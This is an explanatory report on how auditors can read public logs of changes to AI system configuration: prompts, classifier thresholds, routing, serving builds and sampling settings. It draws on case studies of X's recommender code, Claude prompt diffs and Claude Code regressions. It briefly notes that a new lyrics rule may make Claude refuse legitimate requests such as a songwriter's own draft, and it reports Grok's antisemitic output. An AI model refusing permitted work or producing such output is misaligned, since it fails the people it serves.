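# Interpreting logged changes to AI system configuration: what a verifier can conclude

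## What a configuration log records and what it can prove

A configuration log is a public record in which an AI provider enters every change it makes to a deployed system's configuration. Configuration means everything that shapes the system's answers apart from the model's weights (the numbers set during training). It covers standing instructions, filters, settings and the software that runs the model. The log is append-only, so the provider can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones without leaving a trace. A verifier is anyone outside the provider's product team who wants to draw conclusions from the log's entries, such as a regulator, auditor, researcher or customer.

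Calls for such records go back a few years. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, collected comments on AI accountability, and its *AI System Documentation* (2024) reports that one commenter wanted companies to record what they deployed and what they changed before deployment. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes that providers log each change to prompts, classifiers, routing and similar components within a fixed reporting window. Of the nine large providers it examined, eight published release notes, but only two of those flagged safety-relevant changes in them.

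The nearest thing to a configuration log in public use covers only one component, the standing instructions that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes for its consumer apps. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these releases, noted that Anthropic shares past and current versions, though not for Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the updates do not apply to the programming interface (API) through which other companies use Claude.

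### From a request to an answer

When someone asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a headache, the provider's software first puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of the question. In Claude's consumer apps, for instance, the system prompt supplies the current date and encourages the model to format code in a certain way. The software may also add files, search results or notes from earlier conversations. The model receives all of this as one long text.

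A safety classifier, a separate and usually much smaller model, scores how likely that text is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the request, sends it for review or hands it to another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that when the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything that reaches the model, so a file or a web page can trigger this fallback even if the user typed nothing suspicious. At launch the classifier caught almost all biology questions, including everyday health questions. Anthropic retrained it in August 2026, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Retraining the classifier greatly changed what the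 product would do for many users.

If the ibuprofen question passes, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the sampling settings govern how the software picks one. Software can also shift the probabilities before the pick. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the result as

$$P_{\text{served}}(w \mid x) \propto P_{\text{model}}(w \mid x)\, e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

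where *x* is the text so far, *s(w)* is a score that the provider attaches to token *w*, and λ sets how strongly the score counts. Some watermarking schemes for AI text work this way. A provider could use the same device to favour a brand or a political framing, although Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider does.

The model runs inside a serving build, the compiled software that loads the weights and returns the answer. A customer who uses the model through an API cannot see what the build does. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists some changes that could go unseen: running a copy of the weights at lower numerical precision, skipping layers, shortening the context window, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company that serves an open OpenAI model in a stated low-precision format and another that serves the same weights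 without disclosing the precision.

The last step is a check on the output, which can stop an answer halfway through. These checks differ between providers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. A person who knows only the model's name therefore can't predict much about how the system will treat the ibuprofen question.

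### Entry 4127

The following log entry is invented. No provider published it, and it serves as the worked example from here on.

| Field | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | (line absent) | "When asked about medication doses, answer directly; add a caution only if the dose is unusual." |
| Biology classifier, threshold | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Serving build, hash | previous hash | new hash |

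Each row is a diff, the difference between a field's old and new value. The bare entry contains these three diffs, a number and a registration time. Companion evidence is whatever the provider publishes or shows to auditors alongside the entry, such as test results, a stated reason, a summary or source code.

### How the log fixes a statement

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Its useful property is that a change of one bit anywhere produces a completely different fingerprint, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) puts it. In the simplest append-only log, the hash of each entry covers the entry's own content plus the hash of the entry before it:

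$$h_{4127} = H(\text{entry}_{4127},\ h_{4126})$$

If the provider later changes the new threshold in entry 4127 from 0.60 to 0.55, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of a recent hash can recompute the chain and find the mismatch. If no one outside the provider has a copy, the provider can rewrite the entry, recompute all the later hashes and present a chain with no visible fault.

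Bigger logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so a verifier needs only a few of them to confirm that the log contains a given entry (an inclusion proof) or that today's log extends yesterday's without edits (a consistency proof). *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 kilobytes. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has long used this method.

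*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out an Internet standard that generalises those logs. It requires a log to be append-only and to show everyone with access the same sequence of entries, so that the operator cannot show one history to a regulator and another to customers. It also cautions that the log establishes only when it accepted an entry. Entries may appear in a different order from the one in which the provider signed them, and a claim such as "in effect since Monday" is part of the provider's statement, no better supported than the rest of it.

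### What a record should hold

The hashing works as well on an empty record as on a detailed one, so somebody has to specify what the record contains. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) does this in detail. It starts with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model version was live, which prompt templates and sampling settings were active, whether anyone had pushed an emergency fix, and who had authorised it. According to the paper, in many organisations these facts are scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

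Their remedy is a single chronological ledger in which every record has the same core fields: an identifier, a timestamp, the system and actor responsible, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment concerned, a free-form field for details, hashes linking the record to its predecessor, and an optional signature. A change like entry 4127 would be a "ServingConfigChanged" event. For that type, they want the ledger to record the runtime settings that materially affect behaviour, including prompt templates, sampling parameters, retrieval and tool settings, and rollbacks. They ask for enough detail to tell when a configuration change plausibly accounts for a change in outcomes, but not for every low-level setting.

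People write the other half of the ledger. An "Approval" records that someone authorised a step, a "RiskWaiver" records a departure from the standard controls for a limited time or scope, and an "Attestation" is a statement about a matter such as licensing or the completeness of testing. Each entry includes the decision owner's name, a rationale, any conditions, and pointers to supporting documents such as a risk assessment or an evaluation report. Shared identifiers link the two halves, so an auditor can filter the ledger by deployment, sort it by time, and see whether the approval came before the change or was filled in afterwards. Stricter settings can require this order, for example through a rule that no deployment may complete without an approval that covers it.

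Under this scheme, the three diffs in entry 4127 would come with an approval by a named person, a reason for letting the chatbot drop routine cautions about doses, and a pointer to any tests the provider ran at the new threshold. If the provider's policy had set the threshold at 0.50, there would also be a waiver with an end date.

Ojewale and colleagues designed the ledger mainly for use inside and between organisations. They suggest that a company unwilling to share its raw records publish a signed pointer and a few harmless fields, which an outsider can check for integrity without seeing the rest. A public configuration log would probably look more like those fields than like the full ledger. Their evidence is limited to a small Python library, which shows that developers can produce such records with little effort but not how auditors would use them. Their sample record lists a dataset's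 version as "latest" and its licence as "unknown". The hash chain makes any later change to those entries detectable, but a reader a year later could not tell from them which version of the dataset was registered.

### Five claims a reader may draw

Someone who reads entry 4127 may come away believing any of the following:

1. The provider recorded these three changes, in this form, at this time.
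2. The record is true.
3. The new configuration was in force for the answers in question.
4. The change altered the system's behaviour.
5. The change was acceptable.

The log by itself proves that the provider made the record, and nothing further down the list.

Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves only that the issuer produced a statement, which may be false by accident or on purpose. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. To establish that the threshold really went from 0.50 to 0.60, someone independent of the product team has to check the live setting, or the provider has to supply an attestation, here meaning a signed statement about a file or a running program, from a source that the verifier has grounds to trust. The log still helps if a provider logs 0.60 and runs 0.70, because an auditor who finds the real value can compare it with a permanent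 record of the false statement the provider signed. If the provider never logged the change, the auditor has no such statement to compare.

A log entry may be accurate and still have no bearing on the answers a verifier is examining. Providers roll changes out to a fraction of users first, and an app and an API can run on different prompts. A published record can also fail to match the live system, as happened with xAI's chatbot Grok. In May 2025, after a prompt change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI published its system prompts on GitHub and promised regular updates, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). That July, Grok produced antisemitic output, and xAI's account of the incident quoted a prompt line about not being afraid to offend. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*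 reports that this line appears nowhere in the published history, so a verifier using that history to explain Grok's answers would have studied the wrong prompt. Willison blamed the mismatch on a process in which staff updated the public copy by hand.

A verifier needs a link between a particular answer and a particular configuration. Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at their nine providers and found none. The API returns a model name, but the name is the provider's own assertion. Replicate, a hosting company, comes closer because it identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Research proposals go further. Camargo sketches a signed statement that combines hashes of the weights, runtime policies, sampling settings and serving code at a given time. *FlashProve-Next* aims to provide a proof for every response that anyone could check on an ordinary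 computer without seeing the weights or the hidden prompt. Narrower schemes each cover one step. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) deals with whether a declared guardrail ran, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) deals with durable receipts for single policy decisions.

Whether behaviour changed is a matter for measurement. The tester sends the same requests to the old and the new configuration, often enough that random variation between answers cannot pass for an effect. Even a clear difference leaves the cause open, because entry 4127 bundles three changes. Camargo proves a general version of the difficulty. Let *P* be the model's own probabilities for the next token and *Q* any other set of probabilities that uses only tokens the model could have produced. If the provider sets

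$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \frac{Q(w \mid x)}{P(w \mid x)}$$

in the earlier formula, the served probabilities become exactly *Q*. An observer who sees only outputs therefore cannot tell a new model from an old model with a new layer of software on top. The result is simple, and it holds only for observers without other access. A log gives the verifier a list of suspects, which is a real gain over outputs alone, but Ojewale and colleagues make no larger claim for their own ledger: it gives the order of events and does not show that one caused another. To separate the three changes in entry 4127, someone has to run the system with each of them switched on alone, and that takes the provider's cooperation.

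Judging whether a change is acceptable requires a standard and someone to apply it. Camargo points out that proving a policy ran does not prove that the policy is fair, justified or legal. An approval in the ledger shows that a named person agreed to the change, which is direct evidence about the provider's process but only indirect evidence about the change itself. Existing rules do not settle much either, because governance frameworks, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, use words like "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining them. A workable definition is that a change is material if it alters behaviour enough to affect a decision the verifier has to make. A hospital pharmacist deciding whether to let patients use the chatbot will care about the line on medication doses and perhaps not at all about the biology threshold. A biosecurity regulator will probably have the opposite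 priorities. The two could agree on every fact about entry 4127 and still disagree about whether the provider should have made the change.

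## Sorting the changed fields by what can be read from them

Before working out what the logged changes did, a verifier should establish how much of each one can be inspected. Anyone can read the new prompt line in entry 4127. Anyone can also read the threshold of 0.60, but it applies to a score from a classifier that outsiders have never seen, and the new hash only identifies a file.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, did this for a different kind of system, the software that picks and ranks posts on the social network X. They sort its components into four classes:

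- Class I (fully inspectable): the published code contains both the logic and the values it runs with. The formula that scales X's reputation score to a range of 0 to 100 is an example.
- Class II (parameter-dependent): the logic is visible, but the company sets the values elsewhere. X's code multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author, and the live system may use some other number.
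- Class III (interface only): a reader can see the call to a component and what comes back, but not the component itself. X's code attaches labels that the language model Grok has produced for each post, and the release contains neither Grok's prompts nor its weights.
- Class IV (opaque): the reader has only a name. X keeps a table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds, and nothing in the release explains how a post gets onto it.

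### The audit of X's code

X voluntarily published much of its recommender code in 2023 and issued a major update in September 2025. At the first release, X's owner, Elon Musk, said outsiders would be able to work out with reasonable accuracy what users would probably see. The 2025 version has roughly 615,000 lines, which is too much to read from end to end, and a full reading would still miss the weights, thresholds and prompts that X keeps elsewhere.

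Bekavac and Mayer therefore began by listing the components that X's public statements described as live or recently changed, such as the Grok integration and the verification tiers. They then started from the code that assembles a user's "For You" timeline, followed the calls to each listed component, and set aside anything that the current product never calls. For what remained, they traced every signal upstream until it either resolved inside the release or led to an outside service, an unpublished module or a setting held elsewhere. They call the second outcome a dead-end. Finally, they assigned each component a class. They used X's public statements only to decide where to look, and based every claim about the code on the code itself.

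They illustrate the classes by following one post. Suppose a user with a blue checkmark writes a reply, and the system considers showing it to someone who doesn't follow that user. The software draws on about 35 sources of such posts, and settings outside the code determine which of them run (Class II). It drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, a rule written into the code itself (Class I). It then fetches the author's verification status and, if X has switched the Grok layer on, Grok's labels, all from outside services (Class III). A hidden model named Navi, also Class III, predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The base score is a weighted sum,

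$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted probability of engagement type *k* and *w<sub>k</sub>* is its weight. Because the post is a reply and comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 twice at its default settings, which leaves 0.5625 of it.

The release defines 30 ranking weights, all of which default to 0.0. With those values every post would score zero, so the real numbers must come from outside the release. An auditor can learn a little from the permitted ranges. The weight for a user reporting a post lies between −20,000 and 0, so that setting can't push a post up. But 22 of the 30 weights can be positive or negative, and for those an auditor can't tell whether X rewards or penalises the behaviour. A document accompanying the 2023 code did give weights, under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

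The audit found 13 dead-ends on the path that serves the timeline: three in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. They include both ranking models, how Grok produces its labels, the definitions of those labels, the evergreen table, and the switches that determine whether the Grok layer runs. Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrecy and the need to keep spammers from gaming the system would explain some of these gaps, although an outsider can't tell which. They treat the inventory as a list of questions for regulators and researchers who can demand data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

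In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with the blue checkmark, which users can buy, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone. A verifier can't conclude from the deletion alone that X stopped favouring paying users, because the author's verification status still goes into Navi, which may raise or lower the score by an amount that nobody outside X can see. Favouritism is therefore harder to check than it was when the multipliers were in the code.

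These findings concern only published code, so Bekavac and Mayer can't say which parts X runs, with which values, or to what effect. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public repository has had two substantive updates since its first release. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse a separate, rewritten repository that X published in January 2026. That repository seems no more open on the main point, since Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X left out the weights "for security reasons". Ruggero Lazzaroni, a University of Graz researcher who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that he has the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

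### A field that exists may not act

Bekavac and Mayer used a reachability check to set aside code that nothing calls. The 2025 update rebuilt the "For You" product around a single pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. By their count, the leftover files refer to 36 parameters that the current release doesn't define anywhere. All 36 appear, with their default values, in the July 2023 version of the code, and they remain because the clean-up was incomplete. Without that history, each looks like a secret setting, and some look damning, such as filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer say that without the check they would have reported mechanisms that X no longer runs.

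The political-inclination label is a subtler case because the code that produces it is still connected. When the Grok layer is on, it attaches 13 annotations to every post in the ranking pipeline, including one that marks the post's politics with values such as left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. The audit supports this, since no filter, score multiplier or model input in the release uses the label.

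The label can also be used for logging. If X turns on a switch that is off by default, the system records how many left, right and neutral posts it served in each request, along with the viewer's user ID. Nobody can tell from the release whether advertising systems or unpublished models use those counts, so the audit supports only the claim that the label does not affect ranking in the published code, not the broader claim that it has no effect. A verifier who clears a field in a configuration log should word the finding just as narrowly.

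AI configuration can also include settings that have no effect. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens when it picks the next one. According to *Thinking Mode*, a developer documentation page from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the company's models accept a temperature setting in thinking mode but ignore it without returning an error. Thinking mode is on by default. A log entry could therefore accurately record a new temperature for a deployment in thinking mode even though the change had no effect.

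A related setting, top_p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. The English page lists it among the ignored settings, but DeepSeek's Chinese documentation says that one model uses it in thinking mode and treats any value below 0.95 as 0.95. In that case, a logged change from 0.70 to 0.90 would do nothing, while a change from 0.90 to 1.00 would raise the effective value from 0.95 to 1.00. The mismatch is also a reason to test a setting where possible instead of relying on documentation. A customer can test temperature by sending the same request many times at two extreme values.

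Whether a field has any effect can also depend on the product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that automatic switching to a less capable model is on by default in the company's apps, but API customers must set it up themselves. A new fallback rule would therefore affect app users at once and might never affect API customers. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a similar difference between products in who could change Claude's default reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before answering. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could change it, but people on the Pro versions of Cowork or the desktop app could not.

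A dead field can take effect again without any edit to the field itself. xAI attributed Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 to an update to an upstream code path, in an explanation quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update reactivated deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and they stayed active for 16 hours. Until then, a verifier would have been right to class them as dead. It makes sense to keep dead fields on a separate list and check them again whenever an entry changes software that could use them. The new serving build in entry 4127 may be such a change.

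### Ten configuration fields

A configuration log entry like 4127 gives values without the logic, whereas X published its logic and withheld the values. Two of the remedies Bekavac and Mayer ask for, live parameter values and releases versioned in step with production, are roughly what a good configuration log would contain. A log of X's 30 ranking weights would have moved them from Class II to Class I. The typical gap in an AI provider's log is Class III, where outsiders can read a value but can't see the component it goes into.

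Bekavac and Mayer did not classify chatbot settings, so the table below extends their scheme. It applies to an entry with no companion evidence and a field that passes the reachability check. Each field gets the class of the least readable component, other than the main model, that its value depends on.

| Field | What the entry shows | Class | Missing artifact that would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
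| System prompt text | Old and new wording | I | None for the wording; its effect needs tests |
| Sampling temperature | Old and new number | I | None |
| Rollout switch | That some users get the change first, but not how many | II | The live percentage for each user group |
| Tool description | The wording the model receives | III | The tool's source code |
| Safety-classifier threshold | Old and new number | III | What the classifier counts as harmful, and its error rates at both numbers |
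| Routing rule | Topics and the model that takes over | III | Definitions and error rates for the classifiers that detect each topic |
| Reasoning-effort default | Labels such as "high" and "medium" | III | The rule that turns each label into an amount of reasoning, for each model |
| Context-clearing rule | A sentence on what the software deletes and when | III | The code that does the deleting |
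| Classifier version | Old and new version name | IV | The labels the classifier can return and what each one triggers |
| Serving build hash | Two fingerprints | IV | A list of the components in each build |

Temperature is in Class I because its effect on the model's probabilities is simple arithmetic. If the model gives token *w* the probability *P(w | x)*, then at temperature *T* the software samples from

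$$P_T(w \mid x) \propto P(w \mid x)^{1/T}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, their ratio is 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio becomes 16 to 1 and the likelier token's probability rises to about 0.94. The temperature row is the only one in the table that allows a calculation like this.

The threshold entry prints both numbers, but their meaning depends on the provider's classifier. The classifier defines the scale on which 0.60 is a point, and a retrained classifier could give the same request a different score. Bekavac and Mayer found the same layering at X, where readable filters act on Grok's unreadable labels, and they recorded it as "Class II over Class III".

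Routing rules are similar and stay in Class III, but outsiders can measure their results without the provider's help. Anthropic says which kinds of request leave Opus 5.5 and where they go, though the classifiers that decide which requests count are hidden. Potentially dangerous biology goes to Opus 5, for instance, and higher-risk cybersecurity work may go to Opus 4.8. The apps label each answer with the model that wrote it, so an outsider can send the same test questions before and after a change and count how many fall back to another model.

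The same effort label can produce different amounts of reasoning. In DeepSeek's published mapping, a request for "low" effort produces low effort on V4 Flash and high effort on V4 Pro. DeepSeek also announced that it would revise the V4 Pro mapping in early August 2026. A revision like that changes how much reasoning a label produces without changing the label, so a log that covers only the label will have no entry for it.

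A description of a context rule isn't enough, because the code may not match it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug of this kind from March 2026. The company meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. The code instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. A log entry based on the intended design would have been wrong, even if written honestly. Source code would move this field up a class, but it might not have been enough to expose the bug, which had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

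A verifier can usually tell from a Class IV field that something changed and roughly when. Microsoft's Azure returns such a field, system_fingerprint, which represents the backend configuration behind an answer. Customers can watch it for changes, but a new string doesn't show what is different. Descriptive names can be worse than meaningless strings because they lead readers to guess at the meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's Muse agent, which receives the reason "safety blocklist" when it tries to open certain websites, including nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com.

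In entry 4127, the prompt line is a Class I change, the threshold is Class III, and the build is Class IV. Based on this sorting, the verifier can ask the provider for the biology classifier's criteria and its error rates at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60, and for a list of differences between the two builds.

### Where the comparison with recommender code fails

For X's code, Class I means that a reader can reconstruct the behaviour. For example, a reader can tell without running the code that a 49-hour-old post does not get through the ranking pipeline. A system prompt is in Class I only as text, because no one can derive the model's response from the prompt's words.

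In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained that quality had dropped, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing prompt lines to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic misjudged the effect even though it wrote the line, owned the model and could test as much as it liked, so an outsider with only the diff should expect to do worse.

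The same is true of tool descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that were identical except for an edit to one description, and swapped their order to cancel out the models' preference for whichever came first. When the edit added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and should be used whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B chose it more than seven times as often as the unedited tool. Other edits affected only one of the two models. Adding "Developed by Google" made GPT-4.1 use the tool about 1.4 times as often as the unedited one, while Qwen showed no preference. These are old models, and the exact ratios probably don't carry over to current ones. But the same visible edit affected the two models differently, so a verifier can't infer the effect from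 the text alone.

A verifier also cannot assume that the description matches the tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 servers that offer tools to AI models, found thousands with incorrect information about parameters or no information about what the tool returns. In controlled tests, such flaws significantly changed which tool a model picked.

If the main model counted as a component, nearly every row in the table would drop to Class III or stay in Class IV, and the classes would no longer distinguish a readable prompt from an unreadable threshold. The classes are more useful if they measure only how far a reader can follow a change before it reaches the model. To find out what the change does after that, the verifier has to compare outputs.

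Bekavac and Mayer describe this limit in the case of Grok. They argue that even if X released Grok's prompts and weights, an auditor who reran it on the same post might get a different label. X stores one label per post, so the label that shaped a past decision may still exist, and Bekavac and Mayer want auditors to have access to those stored outputs. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a set of answers saved before the change. Outsiders who want to compare answers from before and after the change can collect the earlier ones only while the provider is still running the old configuration.

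## Reading a changed system prompt

To work out what the new line about medication doses in entry 4127 does, a verifier can take six steps:

1. Get the full text of the old and new prompts, since the effect of a line can depend on lines that didn't change.
2. Separate new text from text that the provider moved, reworded or brought back from an older version.
3. Write down what each new line tells the model to do, and under what conditions.
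4. Look for deleted instructions elsewhere, for example in another part of the prompt or in a tool description.
5. Predict how the answers will change before looking at any.
6. Test the prediction by running the model with all the new lines, then removing them one at a time. Engineers call this ablation.

Anthropic published the system prompts for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the change between them is a good practice case.

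### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

A reader of a changed system prompt needs the full old and new texts to check whether a passage marked as added in the diff was already there. For Claude, the old prompt, dated 9 June, is in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), and the new one, dated 1 September, is in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). These are Russian and German documentation pages that give the prompts in the original English. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the two a day after the new one came out. He keeps a public repository of Claude prompts, and an OpenAI model summarizes each change. The model gets both full prompts along with the diff so that it can make this check.

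The most conspicuous addition is a rule against reproducing song lyrics, poems, and passages from books and articles, even in part. Once Claude refuses such a request, it must also refuse narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date, not the user's word. These instructions are specific enough to yield predictions. Fable 5.1 should refuse to reproduce the chorus of a recent hit but should supply a Shakespeare sonnet. It may also refuse some legitimate requests, such as a songwriter's request for help with a draft, because the rule covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song.

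The rule is new to the published prompt, but Claude may already have had a narrower version of it. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, which describes a longer version of the old prompt, lists a ban on reproducing lyrics and poems among the instructions for web search. If that is accurate, Anthropic extended an existing ban to the whole conversation, and testers should see the biggest difference in chats without web search.

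A companion rule bans drawing known characters, and the prompt's example is a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Willison sent Claude that request and got back nearly the sample answer, including its skateboarding axolotl. This is good evidence that the published text reaches the model. Because he used the prompt's own example, though, it is only weak evidence that Claude applies the rule to other characters. A better test would use a character that the prompt never mentions.

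The paragraph on illegal drugs is mostly reworded. Willison lists it as new, though he notes that earlier prompts covered the subject. Under the Fable 5 prompt, Claude already had to decline questions about dosage, timing and combinations, but still give life-saving information. The new version adds three outside harm-reduction websites that Claude can refer people to. The better prediction is therefore that Claude will make more referrals, though a reader who saw only the added paragraph might expect it to refuse more often.

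Some text only looks new because it moved or came back. The advice to acknowledge what went wrong and stay on the problem appears in Willison's excerpt of the new passage on abusive users, but it was a few lines higher in the old prompt. The statement that Claude needn't apologise to rude users is missing from the Fable 5 prompt, but Willison (2025) quoted a version of it from the Opus 4.5 prompt the previous November. Moved text isn't a new rule, although position can matter. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) says that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of their context than near the start.

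### Deleted instructions that survive elsewhere

The Fable 5 prompt told Claude that if a user became abusive, it could give a single warning and then use a tool called end_conversation. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool. The obvious conclusion is that Anthropic no longer wants Claude to end abusive chats.

Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool anyway, and the model described detailed rules for using it. If a user asks to end the chat, Claude first confirms that they understand this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues. Claude attributed these rules to blocks of text that the software adds after the published core prompt, depending on which features are on. Other blocks cover memory, past chats, web search and file creation.

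A model's description of its own instructions doesn't prove what they are, and Willison didn't get Claude to end a chat. But the rules Claude gave are more detailed than the deleted ones and differ from them, so it probably wasn't just repeating the old prompt from memory. The deletion may have removed a duplicate. Anthropic found that it could delete tool instructions from Claude Code's system prompt and keep them in the tool descriptions, though it hasn't said that it did the same here.

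The unpublished blocks change too. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) used a leaked copy of the full prompt and found two changed sections that are missing from the official text. The search instructions used to specify one tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research, but now specify as many as Claude needs to answer well, and no more. Anthropic also added exceptions for rent, bills and savings goals to the list of financial information that Claude should treat as sensitive. If the leak is genuine, a verifier who relied on the official diff would have missed both changes.

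Part of a deleted instruction may also remain elsewhere in the published prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt omits a paragraph that had told Claude not to encourage over-reliance, thank people merely for reaching out, or ask them to keep talking. Breunig suggests that the paragraph may have made conversations end abruptly or, in the worst case, hurt user retention. A verifier should search the rest of the prompt before choosing between these explanations. In both the old and new prompts, the section on refusals tells Claude to respect a user's wish to stop and not to ask them to stay. The change therefore removed the broader instruction about dependence from the core prompt but kept the one about goodbyes. Someone worried about emotional reliance on chatbots should test the middle of a long conversation with a lonely user as well as its end.

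Training can also preserve a behaviour after the instruction for it is deleted. Breunig traced nine instructions through four versions of Opus, including bans on emojis and on the word "honestly". He thinks Anthropic trains many such habits into or out of its models and then drops the instruction, sometimes having to restore it when an unwanted habit returns. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) makes the same guess about instructions that disappeared when Claude Code's prompt went from 188 to 169 lines. Both are outsiders' inferences, but they are a good reason not to assume that a deletion changed the model's behaviour.

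### Which prompts are missing, and how to test the ones that aren't

Anthropic publishes system prompts only for its consumer apps, not for Claude Code, Cowork or the versions of Claude that work inside Chrome, Excel, PowerPoint and Slack. Outsiders can recover parts of Claude Code's prompt because some of it is visible while the program runs. In version 2.0, the tool descriptions came to 851 lines, about five times the length of the system prompt.

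Comparing the app's answers before and after 1 September wouldn't isolate the effect of the prompt, because the model changed too. The same line can also affect one model more than another. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that call for claims that contradict its own knowledge.

Comparing two prompts for a single model is cleaner. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a version dated 9 November, more than three months after Anthropic listed the first Opus 5 prompt. API customers write their own system prompts, so an outsider can give the same model each published version and compare the answers. This comparison is only approximate because it omits the unpublished blocks, but it doesn't require the provider's cooperation.

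### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

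Claude Code normally keeps Claude's old reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to clear that reasoning once, after an idle hour. The caching bug, introduced on 26 March, cleared it on every turn instead, which made Claude forgetful. The bug also prevented the software from reusing text it had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It shipped a fix on 10 April.

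On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added the word-limit line. The line had passed weeks of internal tests, but Anthropic removed it on 20 April after ablation on a broader suite of evaluations showed the 3% drop on one of them.

In a configuration log, these changes would have looked very different from one another:

| Change | In effect | Probable log entry | What a reader could have predicted |
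|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | "High" replaced by "medium" | Faster and somewhat weaker answers, but not how much weaker |
| Clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | A new build, perhaps with a note about clearing reasoning once after an idle hour | Cheaper resumption of old sessions, and nothing about forgetfulness |
| Word limits | 16 to 20 April | The full text of the line | Shorter messages, but not worse code |

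The entry for the caching bug would have looked the most harmless. The word limit would have been the easiest to read, and a reader might well have approved of it.

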